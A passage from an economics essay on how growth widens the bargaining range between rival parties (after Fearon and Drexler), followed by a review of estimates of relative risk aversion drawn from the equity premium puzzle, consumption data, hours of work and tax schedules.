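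Both parties must agree to a settlement, so each must get at least its break-even share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon uses the term "bargaining range" for the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In his example, two players are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each player, so if they are risk-neutral, both would rather accept any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 than fight. Risk aversion widens the range, and Fearon points out that it would create one even if war cost nothing.

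Fearon's example has a fixed prize, but it is easy to add growth. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning, both parties have logarithmic utility, war destroys nothing, and the winner leaves the loser an amount equal to half the original prize and takes the rest. After 50% growth, A needs at least 62.2% of the total to prefer a deal to war, and B needs at least 35.7%, so a deal must give A between 62.2% and 64.3%. After thousandfold growth, A needs only 46.7% and B only 0.1%. This much wider range makes a deal easier to find, although it also gives the parties far more to bargain over.

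Growth can also make up for overconfidence. Fearon observes that if both sides are optimistic about their chances, they may not see that a bargaining range exists. If A and B each believe they have a 90% chance of winning, each will demand 62.2% after 50% growth, and no division can satisfy them both. After thousandfold growth each demands only 46.7%, so both would accept an equal split. Under logarithmic utility, they would first accept one when the total has grown a little over 500-fold, while at γ = 2 fivefold growth is enough.

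### When the loser's remainder grows with the total

All these results assume that a loser keeps a fixed amount. If it keeps a fraction k of the future total instead, ℓ becomes kG and the condition for settling is

u(sG) ≥ p · u(dG) + (1 − p) · u(kG)

At any γ other than 1, u(sG) equals G^(1−γ) · u(s), and the other two utilities contain the same factor. Dividing by G^(1−γ), which is always positive, removes G. Under logarithmic utility, each side contains ln G exactly once, since p · ln G + (1 − p) · ln G = ln G, and subtracting it has the same effect. In both cases the condition becomes

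u(s) ≥ p · u(d) + (1 − p) · u(k)

The break-even probability p* does not depend on growth. If the offer is half the total, and a winner gets 90% and a loser 10%, then p* is 0.50 for a risk-neutral party, 0.62 at γ = 0.5, 0.73 at γ = 1 and 0.90 at γ = 2, whether the total doubles or grows a millionfold.

This follows from the scale independence of CRRA utility, which Wakker notes is unique to these functions. The result also depends on what level of resources counts as zero. Suppose utility is logarithmic in resources above a subsistence minimum of 0.05. With the same shares as before, p* is then 0.78 without growth, 0.76 after 50% growth and 0.73 after thousandfold growth. Growth now makes the gamble slightly more attractive because it leaves a defeated party further above subsistence.

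Intermediate cases can be calculated from R. If the loser's remainder starts at 0.5 and grows with the square root of the total, the break-even multiples are the squares of those in the first table. For a choice between a guaranteed half and a 90% chance of everything, the break-even growth is then about 30-fold at γ = 2 and 262,000-fold at γ = 1.

Guaranteeing the loser even a tiny fraction of the total can undo the effect of growth. If a loser is sure to keep 1%, R can never exceed 100. Under logarithmic utility, a party with a 90% chance of taking everything will settle for half only if R is at least 1,024, so it will never settle. At γ = 2 it needs an R of only 11, so it should settle at any level of growth. Anyone who expects abundance to discourage a bid for dominance therefore has to explain why a defeated party wouldn't share in the abundance.

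### Testing Drexler's claim

To test Drexler's claim in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that abundance leaves little reason to fight for 90% instead of 50%, it helps to rewrite the condition for settling as

(1 − p) · (u(sG) − u(ℓ)) ≥ p · (u(dG) − u(sG))

The left side is the chance of losing multiplied by what a loser forgoes by not settling. The right side is the chance of winning multiplied by what a winner gains over the settlement.

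Under Drexler's logarithmic utility, the winner's extra gain is ln 1.8, or 0.59, at every G, but the amount a loser forgoes grows with G. If A is left with 0.5 after a defeat, that amount is ln G, which is 0.41 after a 50% expansion and 6.91 after a thousandfold one. The odds of victory that A needs therefore rise from about 0.7:1 to nearly 12:1, and p* rises from 0.41 to 0.92.

With logarithmic utility and a fixed remainder, Drexler is right that growth discourages the gamble. His comparison with the initial position is also right, but only because a defeated party is stuck near that position. In his example of a greedy division, the weaker party gets 10% of the enlarged total. If A can expect the same share after a defeat, its p* is 0.73 in both of his scenarios, so the larger expansion gives it no additional reason to settle.

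The table shows p* for both scenarios and both assumptions about the loser.

| γ | 50% expansion, loser keeps 0.5 | Thousandfold expansion, loser keeps 0.5 | Either expansion, loser keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.9996 | 0.90 |

Drexler's stronger claim, that trying to grab everything is a losing proposition after accounting for risk, holds for most parties in the thousandfold column. But a party with logarithmic utility and a 95% chance of winning should still fight unless the expansion is at least about 71,000-fold.

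The claim is much more secure if γ is above 1, and a footnote by Drexler offers some support for that. He writes that most people would be far more motivated to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million. He takes this to mean that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person views it, but a γ above 1 produces the same preference without any change of viewpoint. At γ = 2, the first doubling is worth a thousand times as much as the second. The gain in utility from taking 90% instead of 50% then shrinks as the total grows, from 0.59 after a 50% expansion to 0.0009 after a thousandfold one. At γ = 0.5, it grows from 0.59 to about 15.

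Drexler limits his claim to a single large move, and the result can change if the same growth comes in small steps. A thousandfold expansion is about 17 successive expansions of 50%. Suppose A and B always hold half each, and A looks only one step ahead, expecting to keep its current holdings if it loses. Under logarithmic utility, A's p* is 0.41 at every step, regardless of its wealth. With even odds of winning, A would therefore find the gamble attractive each time, although it should clearly settle if it considers the whole expansion at once.

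## Estimating risk aversion from asset prices: the equity premium puzzle

The break-even growth multiple is so sensitive to γ that a party needs evidence for the value it chooses. Share prices are an obvious source. Shares have earned far more than safe government debt over the long run, and economists call the gap between the two average returns the equity premium. If the gap is a reward for bearing risk, its size should show how strongly investors dislike risk. The standard calculation gives a γ of nearly 50, which almost no economist accepts. Most attempts to explain the premium with a more believable γ give values between 2 and 10, and some economists think the premium has little to do with risk.

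### How returns depend on γ

An investor who buys an asset gives up consumption now in return for more later. The later payoff is worth more to her if it arrives when she is consuming little. Suppose consumption is 100 today and is equally likely to be 90 or 110 next year. A "boom asset" pays 10 if consumption rises and nothing if it falls, while a "slump asset" does the reverse. Both pay 5 on average. At γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1.23 times as much in the slump as today, and 0.83 times as much in the boom. Leaving impatience aside, the investor will pay 6.17 for the slump asset and 4.13 for the boom asset. At those prices the boom asset returns 21% on average and the slump asset loses 19%. Investors accept that loss because the slump asset, like insurance, pays out when they most need the money.

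The ratio of the two prices is (110/90)^γ, so an economist could work out γ from the prices alone. At γ = 2 the slump asset costs 1.5 times as much as the boom asset, and at γ = 10 it costs 7.4 times as much.

Shares are mostly boom assets. If an investor holds both shares and safe bills, moving a little money from one to the other can't make her better off, so the average of (1 + g)^(−γ) · (Re − Rf) must be zero. Here g is the growth of her consumption, Re is the return on shares and Rf is the return on bills. When g is small, (1 + g)^(−γ) is close to 1 − γg, and the condition becomes

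average Re − Rf ≈ γ · cov(Re, g)

The covariance, cov(Re, g), is the correlation between share returns and consumption growth multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Shares can therefore be very volatile and still earn only a small premium if their returns are weakly correlated with consumption growth.

### Mehra and Prescott's test

*The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985), which gave the puzzle its name, compared American returns from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, shares earned 6.98% a year and short-term, nearly riskless debt earned 0.80%, a premium of 6.18 percentage points. Consumption per head grew by about 1.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points.

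Mehra and Prescott then built a model economy in which one household with CRRA utility stands in for everybody and consumes everything a single firm produces. Each year consumption either grows by 5.4% or shrinks by 1.8%, with probabilities that match the average, spread and year-to-year pattern of the American data. A share is a claim on all of the firm's future output. They tried values of γ up to 10 with every degree of impatience, and kept the combinations that gave a safe interest rate between 0% and 4%. The largest premium among these combinations was 0.35%.

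Mehra and Prescott defended the limit of 10 by citing earlier studies of portfolios, farmers, saving and business cycles, whose estimates ran from near zero to about 2, though they admitted that each study was open to challenge. They also wanted a limit because, at a very high γ, tiny changes in the assumed pattern of consumption can produce almost any pair of returns. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) reports that economists now plug this limit of 10 into their models more often than any other value, and that many simply cite Mehra and Prescott for it.

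Changing the details of the model raised the premium only slightly. Assuming more extreme growth rates raised the largest premium to only 0.39%. Real shares are riskier than a claim on total output, because a company pays its workers and lenders before its shareholders. But assuming that 90% of expected output was committed in advance added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the premium.

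### Where the figure of nearly 50 comes from

A simpler version of the model gives the γ that would fit the data. In *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (2003), Mehra and Prescott assume that growth in one year is independent of growth in the next. Since a share is a claim on consumption in this model, its return moves one for one with consumption growth, and the covariance is simply the variance of growth:

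premium = γ · σ²

With a standard deviation of about 3.6%, σ² is 0.00125, so each unit of γ adds only an eighth of a percentage point to the premium. The observed premium is 0.0595 in continuously compounded terms, which requires γ = 0.0595 / 0.00125 = 47.6.

Real share returns vary far more than consumption, but the two are only loosely correlated. Mankiw and Zeldes (1991), in *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders*, used the measured covariance instead. For 1890–1979, the correlation was 0.40 and the standard deviations were 3.6% for consumption growth and 16.7% for the excess return on shares, which gives a γ of 26.3. Correcting for a bias that comes from using annual averages lowers it to 17.5. For 1948–88 they got 89, because consumption was much steadier after the war and the premium was higher. The formula gives a reliable γ only if the data are reliable, and here the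 estimates from two periods of the same country's history differ by a factor of five after the correction.

To show what such numbers mean, Mankiw and Zeldes consider an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000. The table gives the certainty equivalent for each γ, including γ = 47.6 in the last row, calculated with the same formula.

| γ | Sure amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | $70,711 |
| 3 | $63,246 |
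| 5 | $58,566 |
| 10 | $53,991 |
| 20 | $51,858 |
| 30 | $51,209 |
| 47.6 | $50,749 |

At γ = 30, a person who is certain of at least $50,000 would trade an even chance of another $50,000 for a sure $1,209. Mankiw and Zeldes find even the choice at γ = 20 implausible. A γ of 47.6 implies a similarly implausible choice in a gamble on dominance. If defeat would leave a party with 0.5, it would prefer a sure 0.58 to a 99.9% chance of taking everything, no matter how large the total became.

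### The low safe interest rate

A high γ also makes the wrong prediction about interest rates. In the same model, the safe rate is

r = −ln β + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Here β is the weight people give to utility one year away, and μ is average consumption growth, about 1.7% a year. The −ln β term reflects impatience. The γμ term arises because people who expect to be richer want to borrow against the future. They can't all borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until they no longer want to. The last term reflects precaution, since people who fear a bad year save more, which lowers the rate.

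The table shows both predictions for β = 0.99, using continuously compounded rates.

| γ | Premium | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 12.0% |
| 27.6 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 47.6 | 6.0% | −59% |
| Observed | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The economist Philippe Weil called this the risk-free rate puzzle. With any ordinary γ, the predicted safe rate is too high. A γ of 27.6 roughly fits the safe rate but accounts for only a little over half of the premium. Mehra and Prescott show that a γ of nearly 48 can fit both if β is 0.55, but people would have to value next year's utility at little more than half of utility now. With a γ that high, an extra percentage point of expected growth would also raise the safe rate by almost 48 percentage points. South Korea grew much faster than the United States in the 1980s, yet its real interest rates were not noticeably higher.

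The difficulty arises because CRRA utility has one parameter, γ, for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. Economists measure the second by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how readily people shift consumption between years when interest rates change. Under CRRA, this elasticity always equals 1/γ.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin devised preferences that let the two numbers differ. A person can then be very averse to risk without wanting to borrow heavily against a richer future, so high risk aversion no longer implies a high safe rate. Mehra and Prescott accept that this could solve the interest-rate puzzle, but point out that it requires a large elasticity, while other evidence suggests a small one. These preferences alone don't explain the premium. If each year's growth is independent of the last, the premium is still γ times the covariance,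 so γ must be as high as before.

When a party makes a one-off choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble, and all payoffs arrive on the same date, only its attitude to risk matters. Epstein–Zin preferences then rank the options exactly as CRRA utility with the same γ does, so the party can use a γ estimated this way in the break-even formulas.

### Rare disasters

Mehra and Prescott's data include no year of wartime devastation in the United States, and consumption falls by 1.8% in the worst year of their main model. If investors fear something much worse, they could demand a large premium without being extraordinarily risk-averse. Thomas Rietz proposed this explanation in 1988, but many economists thought the disasters he assumed were unrealistically large and frequent.

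Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, checked this against the historical record. Among 35 countries over 100 years, he counted 60 episodes in which output per head fell by at least 15%, excluding the demobilizations that followed the world wars. That is a 1.7% chance per country per year. The average fall was 29%, and the largest, in Germany and Greece during and just after the Second World War, was 64%.

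Barro's list makes it possible to estimate how large a γ the disasters require. Suppose a disaster destroys a fraction b of output, shares lose the same fraction, and bills keep their value. An extra unit of consumption is then worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as before. At γ = 4, for instance, it is worth 16 times as much after a loss of half. If h is the annual chance of a disaster, disasters add

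h · average of b · ((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)

to the premium. The table applies this to Barro's 60 episodes, and then again without the ten worst.

| γ | All 60 disasters | Without the ten worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 0.8% |

A γ of about 4, less than a tenth of what the simple model needs, is enough to produce a premium of 6%. But 85% of the premium at γ = 4 comes from the ten worst episodes, all in the Second World War, in which output fell by 45% or more. Without those ten, γ would have to be nearly 9 to produce the same premium.

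This calculation assumes that bills keep their value in disasters, which makes the premium easier to explain. In fact, bills often lose value too. German bills lost 15.6% a year in real terms during the First World War, and Barro's model allows for partial default. If bills offer less protection, investors have less reason to prefer them to shares, so explaining the premium requires a higher γ. Later versions of the theory, which use more data, need values of about 3.5 to 6.

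These disasters are the closest that asset-price evidence comes to a lost bid for dominance, since most of the large ones involved war or occupation. In *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Jin (2011) write that "good estimates of this parameter do not exist" for γ, but they consider rare disasters a promising source of one. However, a party that ends up with 0.5 when it could have settled for 500 has lost 99.9%, far more than was lost in any episode on Barro's list.

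### Slow changes in growth

Investors may instead fear long periods of disappointing growth. *Risks for the Long Run* (Bansal and Yaron, 2004) assumes that expected growth drifts very slowly, with about 98% of any change surviving from one month to the next and half remaining almost three years later. A fall of 0.01 percentage points in expected monthly growth eventually leaves consumption 0.5% lower, so bad news can depress share prices sharply before consumption has moved much. Uncertainty also varies in the model, and investors dislike increases in it.

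Bansal and Yaron's main results use Epstein–Zin preferences with γ = 10 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5. CRRA utility doesn't allow this combination, because an elasticity of 1.5 would require γ to be 0.67. With these values, they can account for the premium, the low safe rate and much of the volatility of share prices.

The model depends on a small, persistent drift in growth. Bansal and Yaron acknowledge that, with limited data, statisticians can barely distinguish growth with such a drift from growth that is independent from year to year. They take this to mean that the data permit their assumption, but it also means that the data give it little direct support. Beeler and Campbell find that American consumption and dividends show less persistence than the model implies. If the drift is weaker than Bansal and Yaron assume, a γ of 10 is too low to explain the premium.

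### Habit

Another explanation is that people judge their consumption against what they are used to. In the simplest version, utility depends on c − x, where x is a habitual level, and the effective risk aversion is

γ / (1 − x/c)

If habit accounts for 80% of consumption, a 10% fall in consumption halves the amount above habit, and a person with γ = 2 reacts to small risks as if γ were 10. For the same person to react as if γ were 47.6, habit would have to account for about 96% of consumption.

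In a model by John Campbell and John Cochrane, consumption falls towards its habitual level in recessions, so risk aversion rises steeply just as shares are doing badly. Mehra and Prescott report that the model fits both consumption and asset prices, but they doubt that people's risk aversion varies as much as the model requires. They conclude that habit models explain the safe rate better than the premium, because the models still require an implausibly large effective risk aversion.

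A party weighing a gamble on dominance shouldn't simply use the effective figure, because it applies to small changes around today's consumption. If consumption rises a hundredfold and habit stays where it is, x/c falls almost to zero and effective risk aversion falls back almost to γ. A loser left with exactly its habitual level consumes nothing above habit, which causes the same problem as setting ℓ = 0. So even if habit explains the premium perfectly, no single figure for risk aversion applies to both winning and losing.

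Share prices don't settle whether habit or slow changes in growth is the better explanation. Bansal, Gallant and Tauchen (2007) fitted a model of each kind to the same data and found that the two models did equally well by the usual statistical standards.

### Whose consumption counts

The calculations so far use average consumption, but most people in the period owned no shares. Mankiw and Zeldes found that only 27.6% of American families in a 1984 survey held any. They used the survey's data on food spending from 1970 to 1984 to track owners and non-owners separately. Spending by families with more than $10,000 in shares varied more and moved more closely with the stock market, so its covariance with share returns was over seven times that of other families.

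Using only these shareholders' consumption lowers the implied γ from 100 to 35. Mankiw and Zeldes still consider that too high, but they note that the shareholders' covariance was about three times that of the whole sample. If that ratio also held from 1890 to 1979, a γ of about 6 would explain the premium over that longer period.

The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The survey covers only food and provides 13 usable years of growth. Mankiw and Zeldes also sort families by the shares they held in 1984, although some had probably bought them only recently. These limitations do not necessarily bias the result in the theory's favor. Mankiw and Zeldes suspect that separating owners from non-owners more cleanly would show an even larger difference, and hence a lower γ.

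Average consumption can also hide risks that fall on individuals. In a recession it may drop by 2% because a few people lose their jobs while most lose nothing. George Constantinides and Darrell Duffie argued that investors want extra compensation for holding shares because shares fall when people are more likely to lose their jobs, a risk nobody can fully insure against. Mehra and Prescott cite researchers who could fit the premium with a γ of 2 to 4 using household spending, but with no value of γ using average consumption. Mehra and Prescott also mention simulations in which people who face such risks protect themselves quite well by saving, in which case the risks would explain little of the premium. How much these risks explain therefore depends heavily on how long a loss of income lasts.

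### Whether the premium really measures risk

All these explanations assume that the premium is a payment for risk. Mehra and Prescott think that most of it is not, and attribute the high post-war premium mainly to taxes and limits on borrowing. They say that estimating γ from share prices while ignoring such frictions is like measuring gravity by dropping a feather from the Leaning Tower of Pisa while ignoring air resistance. *The Equity Premium Puzzle* (Mehra 2007) also concludes that the premium is not a reward for risk that investors can't diversify away. On this view, the historical returns are compatible with a γ of 1 or 2 but provide no evidence for it.

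The historical premium might also be misleadingly high. Mehra and Prescott list averages from 4.1% for 1802–1998 to 8.4% for 1926–2000, and find a premium of zero before the Civil War. The early figures are unreliable, though. The share index for 1802–20 consisted of seven banks. Researchers later picked companies with the benefit of hindsight, which makes shares look better than they were, and the original index left out dividends, which makes them look worse. The premium also rose from 3.9% in 1889–1933 to 8.9% in 1934–2000, largely because safe returns fell.

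Edward McQuarrie argued in 2023 that American returns in the twentieth century don't generalize. In a longer and more international record, he finds that shares beat bonds over some periods of several decades, lost to them over others, and roughly matched them over the rest. If he is right, investors could not have counted on the premium that the usual data show, and part of it was luck.

How much this matters depends on how the premium is explained. In the simple model, γ is proportional to the premium, so halving the premium from 6% to 3% lowers γ from about 48 to 24. The premium would have to be under 0.4% to give a γ of 3. Sampling error matters nearly as much as the choice of period. Mehra and Prescott report a standard error of 1.76 percentage points, so a 95% range for the premium runs from about 2.7% to 9.6%, which implies a γ between about 22 and 77. In Barro's disaster model, by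 contrast, the predicted premium rises so steeply with γ that halving the premium lowers γ only from about 4 to 3.2.

### Choosing a range

The table lists the γ that each explanation requires.

| Explanation of the premium | γ |
|---|---|
| Reward for ordinary swings in average consumption | 17.5 to 89 |
| The same, with risk separated from timing | Equally high |
| Rare disasters | About 3.5 to 6 |
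| Slow changes in growth | 10 |
| Habit | Can be low, but effective risk aversion is very high |
| Limited share ownership | 35, or about 6 over the longer period |
| Job loss and other uninsured risks | 2 to 4 |
| Taxes and borrowing limits | No estimate |

A party that accepts one of these explanations should use the range that goes with it. Someone who thinks investors mainly fear wars and depressions has a reason to use a γ of 3.5 to 6, and someone persuaded by Bansal and Yaron should use 10. The figures above 17 are hard to defend because they imply absurd choices over ordinary sums. A party that isn't sure can reasonably try values from 2 to 10, although the decision changes little once γ is above 3.

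Share prices can't rule out a lower γ, though. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would leave almost all of the premium unexplained, even with Barro's disasters. But that counts against it only if the premium is a reward for risk, which the data on returns and average consumption cannot establish.

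## Estimating risk aversion from consumption, work, taxes and life satisfaction

Share prices are compatible with almost any γ from 1 to 10. Other evidence comes from how people spread their spending over time, how much they work when wages change, how governments tax rich and poor, and how satisfied people with different incomes say they are. Most of these methods give a γ between 1 and 2, but not all of them measure attitudes to risk.

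A CRRA function can describe three different attitudes. At γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to someone who consumes 50 as to someone who consumes 100. That ratio has a different meaning in each setting:

- **Over risk:** a person who is equally likely to consume 50 or 100 would give up as much as four units in the good outcome to gain one in the bad outcome.
- **Over time:** a person who will consume 50 this year and 100 next year would give up as much as four units next year for one more now, leaving impatience aside.
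- **Between people:** a government that counts everyone's utility equally would take as much as four units from a person with 100 to give one to a person with 50.

With a single γ, the answer is four each time. Real people may not be so consistent. Someone might hate gambling but not mind a lean year before a rich one. A gamble on dominance is a choice about risk, so a party needs a further argument to use a γ measured from trade-offs over time or between people.

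### Consumption over time

Suppose a household spends one unit less this year and invests it at an interest rate r, so that it can spend 1 + r more next year. If it has already planned its spending well, this swap leaves it no better or worse off. The utility it gives up now must equal the utility it expects to gain later. Economists call this condition the consumption Euler equation. Under CRRA it is

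c₁^(−γ) = β · average of (1 + r) · c₂^(−γ)

Here c₁ and c₂ are consumption this year and next, and β is again the weight on utility one year away. If nothing is uncertain, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(c₂/c₁) = (ln(1 + r) + ln β) / γ

Each extra percentage point of interest raises consumption growth by about 1/γ points. If the interest rate rises from 2% to 4% and consumption growth rises by half a point, γ is 4. The household faces no risk here, so γ measures only how much it dislikes uneven spending over time. CRRA uses the same parameter for risk aversion, so it implies that the household's risk aversion is also 4.

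Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of this response from 169 published studies. The average was about 0.5, which would make γ about 2. But he found that researchers too often discard negative and statistically insignificant results, which raises the average by about 0.5. After he corrected for this, the studies of national data gave an average response of zero. Taken literally, that would make risk aversion infinite, and a party with infinite risk aversion would turn down any gamble that could leave it even slightly worse off than the guarantee.

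Studies of individual households give more believable numbers. In an earlier version, *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2013), Havranek puts the corrected response at 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own financial assets, or a γ of about 2.5 to 3.3. He prefers this group because the Euler equation need not hold for people who don't take part in asset markets. He also finds no support for responses above 0.8, so on this measure γ should be at least 1.25.

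Havránek, Horváth and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, found that when expected returns change, households in rich countries shift more of their consumption between years than households in poor countries do. This may be because poor households spend most of their money on food and rent, which they can't put off.

### Separating risk from timing

To measure risk aversion separately from preferences about timing, most researchers use the Epstein–Zin preferences described earlier. A household with these preferences first uses γ to reduce next year's uncertain prospects to a certainty equivalent, then uses the elasticity of intertemporal substitution to weigh that amount against this year's consumption. The resulting Euler equation contains the return on the household's whole portfolio as well as its consumption growth. When γ equals one divided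 by the elasticity, the portfolio return drops out, leaving the CRRA version.

Elminejad and colleagues gathered every usable estimate they could find from studies that make this separation, 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. The median γ was 1.26 in economics journals and 17.82 in finance journals, while a few huge estimates raised the averages to 7.5 and 45. Finance studies rely almost entirely on asset prices, so the equity premium puzzle arises again in their estimates.

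These averages are probably too high because of publication bias. A negative γ would mean that people enjoy risk, so a researcher who finds one will suspect a mistake and may try another method or leave the result out. A γ that is too high by the same amount looks less suspicious, because theory sets no upper limit.

Suppose, for example, that the true γ is 1 and researchers never report a negative estimate. The less precise their estimates are, the more the published average exaggerates γ. With a standard error of 0.2, almost no estimates are negative and the published average stays at 1. With a standard error of 2, the average is 2, and with a standard error of 10, it is more than 8.

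The basic correction makes use of this pattern. Elminejad and colleagues fit the line

estimate = a + b · standard error

and read off a, the γ that a perfectly precise study would find. In economics journals a comes out at about 1, and in finance journals at 1 to 3. Since the bias need not follow a straight line, they also tried five more flexible techniques. These gave values from 0.4 to 1.2 for economics but from 0.6 to 11 for finance. The technique behind the 11 failed a test of its assumptions. Taking all the evidence together, they recommend 1 for economics and 2 to 7 for finance, and they kept these figures in the journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025).

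However, the correction may be too large. Most of the techniques assume that, without publication bias, imprecise studies would find the same γ on average as precise ones. That assumption fails if a better method gives both a higher γ and a larger standard error, and the correction would then remove a real difference. Only the technique behind the 0.6 estimate avoids this assumption, and it implies even stronger bias.

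The estimates also depend to a worrying degree on technical choices. Other things equal, studies with quarterly data report a γ about 4.5 higher than studies with annual data, and using American data adds about 6. How often spending is measured does not change how risk-averse people are. Elminejad and colleagues also calculated what an ideal study would find, and got 1.2 for economics and 7.2 for finance. But the 95% intervals run from about −10 to 13 and from −4 to 18, so these figures are much less certain than they look.

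Economists who build models rarely use a value as low as 1. Elminejad and colleagues found 446 assumed values of γ in 200 published studies, with a median of 6. The most common assumption was 10, Mehra and Prescott's limit, whereas the most common estimate was 1. A party that looked up a typical assumed value would therefore favor settling much more strongly than the estimates support. For a choice between half the total and a 90% chance of everything, with 0.5 left after a defeat, the break-even growth multiple is 1.3 at γ = 10 but 512 at γ = 1.

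Household data provide some support for low risk aversion, even without a separate parameter for the timing of spending. *The Rate of Risk Aversion May Be Lower Than You Think* tests the Euler equation on the spending of individual households instead of national averages. If one ignores measurement error, the data are statistically consistent with a γ between 1 and 3.

### Hours of work

A pay rise gives people a reason to work more, because each hour buys more. But it also makes them richer, so they need the extra purchases less. How quickly that need falls depends on γ, so data on hours worked can help estimate it.

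If someone lives entirely on her wages and her hourly wage rises by 1%, an hour of work buys her 1% more. If she keeps working the same hours, she also consumes 1% more, which makes each extra unit of consumption worth γ% less to her. The benefit of an hour's work therefore changes by about (1 − γ)%. The two effects cancel when γ = 1, so she keeps her hours the same, and she works less when γ is above 1.

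Very high values of γ imply strange behaviour. Suppose the unpleasantness of an extra hour of work rises with the square of the hours already worked, and a person who works 40 hours a week gets her wage doubled. At γ = 2 she cuts her week to about 34 hours, and at γ = 10 to 24. At γ = 47.6, the value that fits the equity premium in the simple model, she cuts it to 21 hours and earns barely more than before, because she has almost no use for extra money.

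People do not react like this. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, turned the observation into a formula. If the pleasure people get from consumption does not depend on how much they work, then

γ = (1 + earnings / unearned income) · (income effect / substitution effect)

The income effect is the percentage by which hours fall when unearned income, such as dividends or a spouse's pay, rises by 1%. The substitution effect is the percentage by which hours rise when the wage rises by 1% and the person's standard of living stays the same. If earnings are twice unearned income, the first bracket equals 3, so an income effect of 0.1 and a substitution effect of 0.3 give γ = 3 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 1.

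Chetty applied the formula to 33 sets of estimates covering groups such as married women, working-age men, retired people and low-income families. The implied γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78, with only three values above 1.25. Estimates of how strongly people respond to wages differ across the studies, but γ depends only on the ratio of the two effects. Economists agree much more closely that higher wages do not make people work much less, and this keeps the ratio low.

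The formula could still understate γ if working makes people want to consume more, for instance because they have to commute and eat out. They might then keep working after a pay rise even if extra money would otherwise mean little to them. To estimate how large this effect could be, Chetty looked at how much consumption falls when people stop working. It falls by less than 10% after a job loss, by about 10% after a long-term disability and by less than 15% on retirement. Part of each fall comes from having less money, so he takes 15% as the most that a change in tastes could explain. Allowing for the full 15% raises the average γ from 0.71 to 0.97.

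The same adjustment gives his upper bound. If a permanent pay rise leaves hours unchanged and unearned income is half of earnings, γ is 1.5. The 15% allowance raises this to 1.94. For γ to be well above 2, hours would have to fall more sharply than in any of the 33 sets of estimates. Hours did fall as wages rose over the past century, but too slowly to imply a γ above the bound.

Chetty mentions a similar argument by the economist Louis Kaplow about spending on safety. If extra money loses value quickly as people get richer, richer people should pay far more to reduce their risk of dying. Under CRRA, a person who is twice as rich should pay at least 2^γ times as much for the same reduction in risk, or more than a thousand times as much at γ = 10.

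Hours of work alone don't reveal risk aversion, though. They can show that someone prefers one combination of money and leisure to another, but not how strongly, and γ depends on the strength of the preference. Chetty sets the scale for that strength with his evidence on job loss and disability, where people face uncertainty about how much they will work. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026), a paper on inferring risk attitudes from choices between assets that pay out in different circumstances, notes that his method requires such an estimate first.

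The result also depends on expected utility, the theory that people rank gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. Chetty points out that studies of shares and insurance find much more risk aversion than his bound allows. He concludes that people must have some reason for avoiding risk besides the falling value of extra money, such as fixed commitments or a particular dislike of losses. His low values of γ are appropriate for a party that wants γ to reflect how much additional resources are worth to it, but too low for one that wants to copy how cautiously people actually behave.

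The difference between a risk aversion of 0.71 and one of 0.97 can determine whether a party ever settles. Suppose a party is offered half but has a 90% chance of taking everything. At 0.71 it would gamble however much the total grew, because that is below the threshold of 0.85 for this choice. At 0.97 it would settle, but only if the total grew about 1,100-fold.

### Taxes

Rich people pay a larger fraction of their income in tax than poor people in most countries. If a government chose its tax rates so that everyone makes the same sacrifice of utility, the rates reveal the γ it had in mind. A person with income Y who pays tax T would then lose

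u(Y) − u(Y − T) = the same amount for everyone

At γ = 1 equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage. At a higher γ a rich person's money is worth so little to her that she must pay a higher percentage to feel the same loss. Working out how T has to change with Y under CRRA gives

γ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

The marginal rate is the tax on the last pound earned. If someone pays 30% of her income in tax and 40% on her last pound, the implied γ is ln 0.6 / ln 0.7 = 1.43. If she paid only 25% on average, with the same marginal rate, it would be 1.78, so the estimate is sensitive to which taxes and benefits the researcher includes.

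Evans (2005), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Consumption*, applied this method to 20 OECD countries and found an average of about 1.4. Groom and Maddison (2019), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, combined it with several other methods and found about 1.5 for Britain.

These estimates are reliable only if the assumption of equal sacrifice holds. If a government wanted to maximize total utility instead, and taxes didn't discourage work, it would make everyone's income equal at any γ above zero, so its tax rates couldn't be used to estimate γ. Real tax schedules also depend on elections, lobbying and the fear that high earners will leave. Even if a government does believe in equal sacrifice, its tax rates reflect its judgement about fairness between people, which is different from its willingness to gamble with the country's future.

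### Values in official use

Governments also choose a γ explicitly when they compare the costs and benefits of public projects. They use it to give less weight to benefits for future generations, who will probably be richer, and more weight to benefits for poor households, to whom a pound is worth more. Officials usually call it the elasticity of marginal utility.

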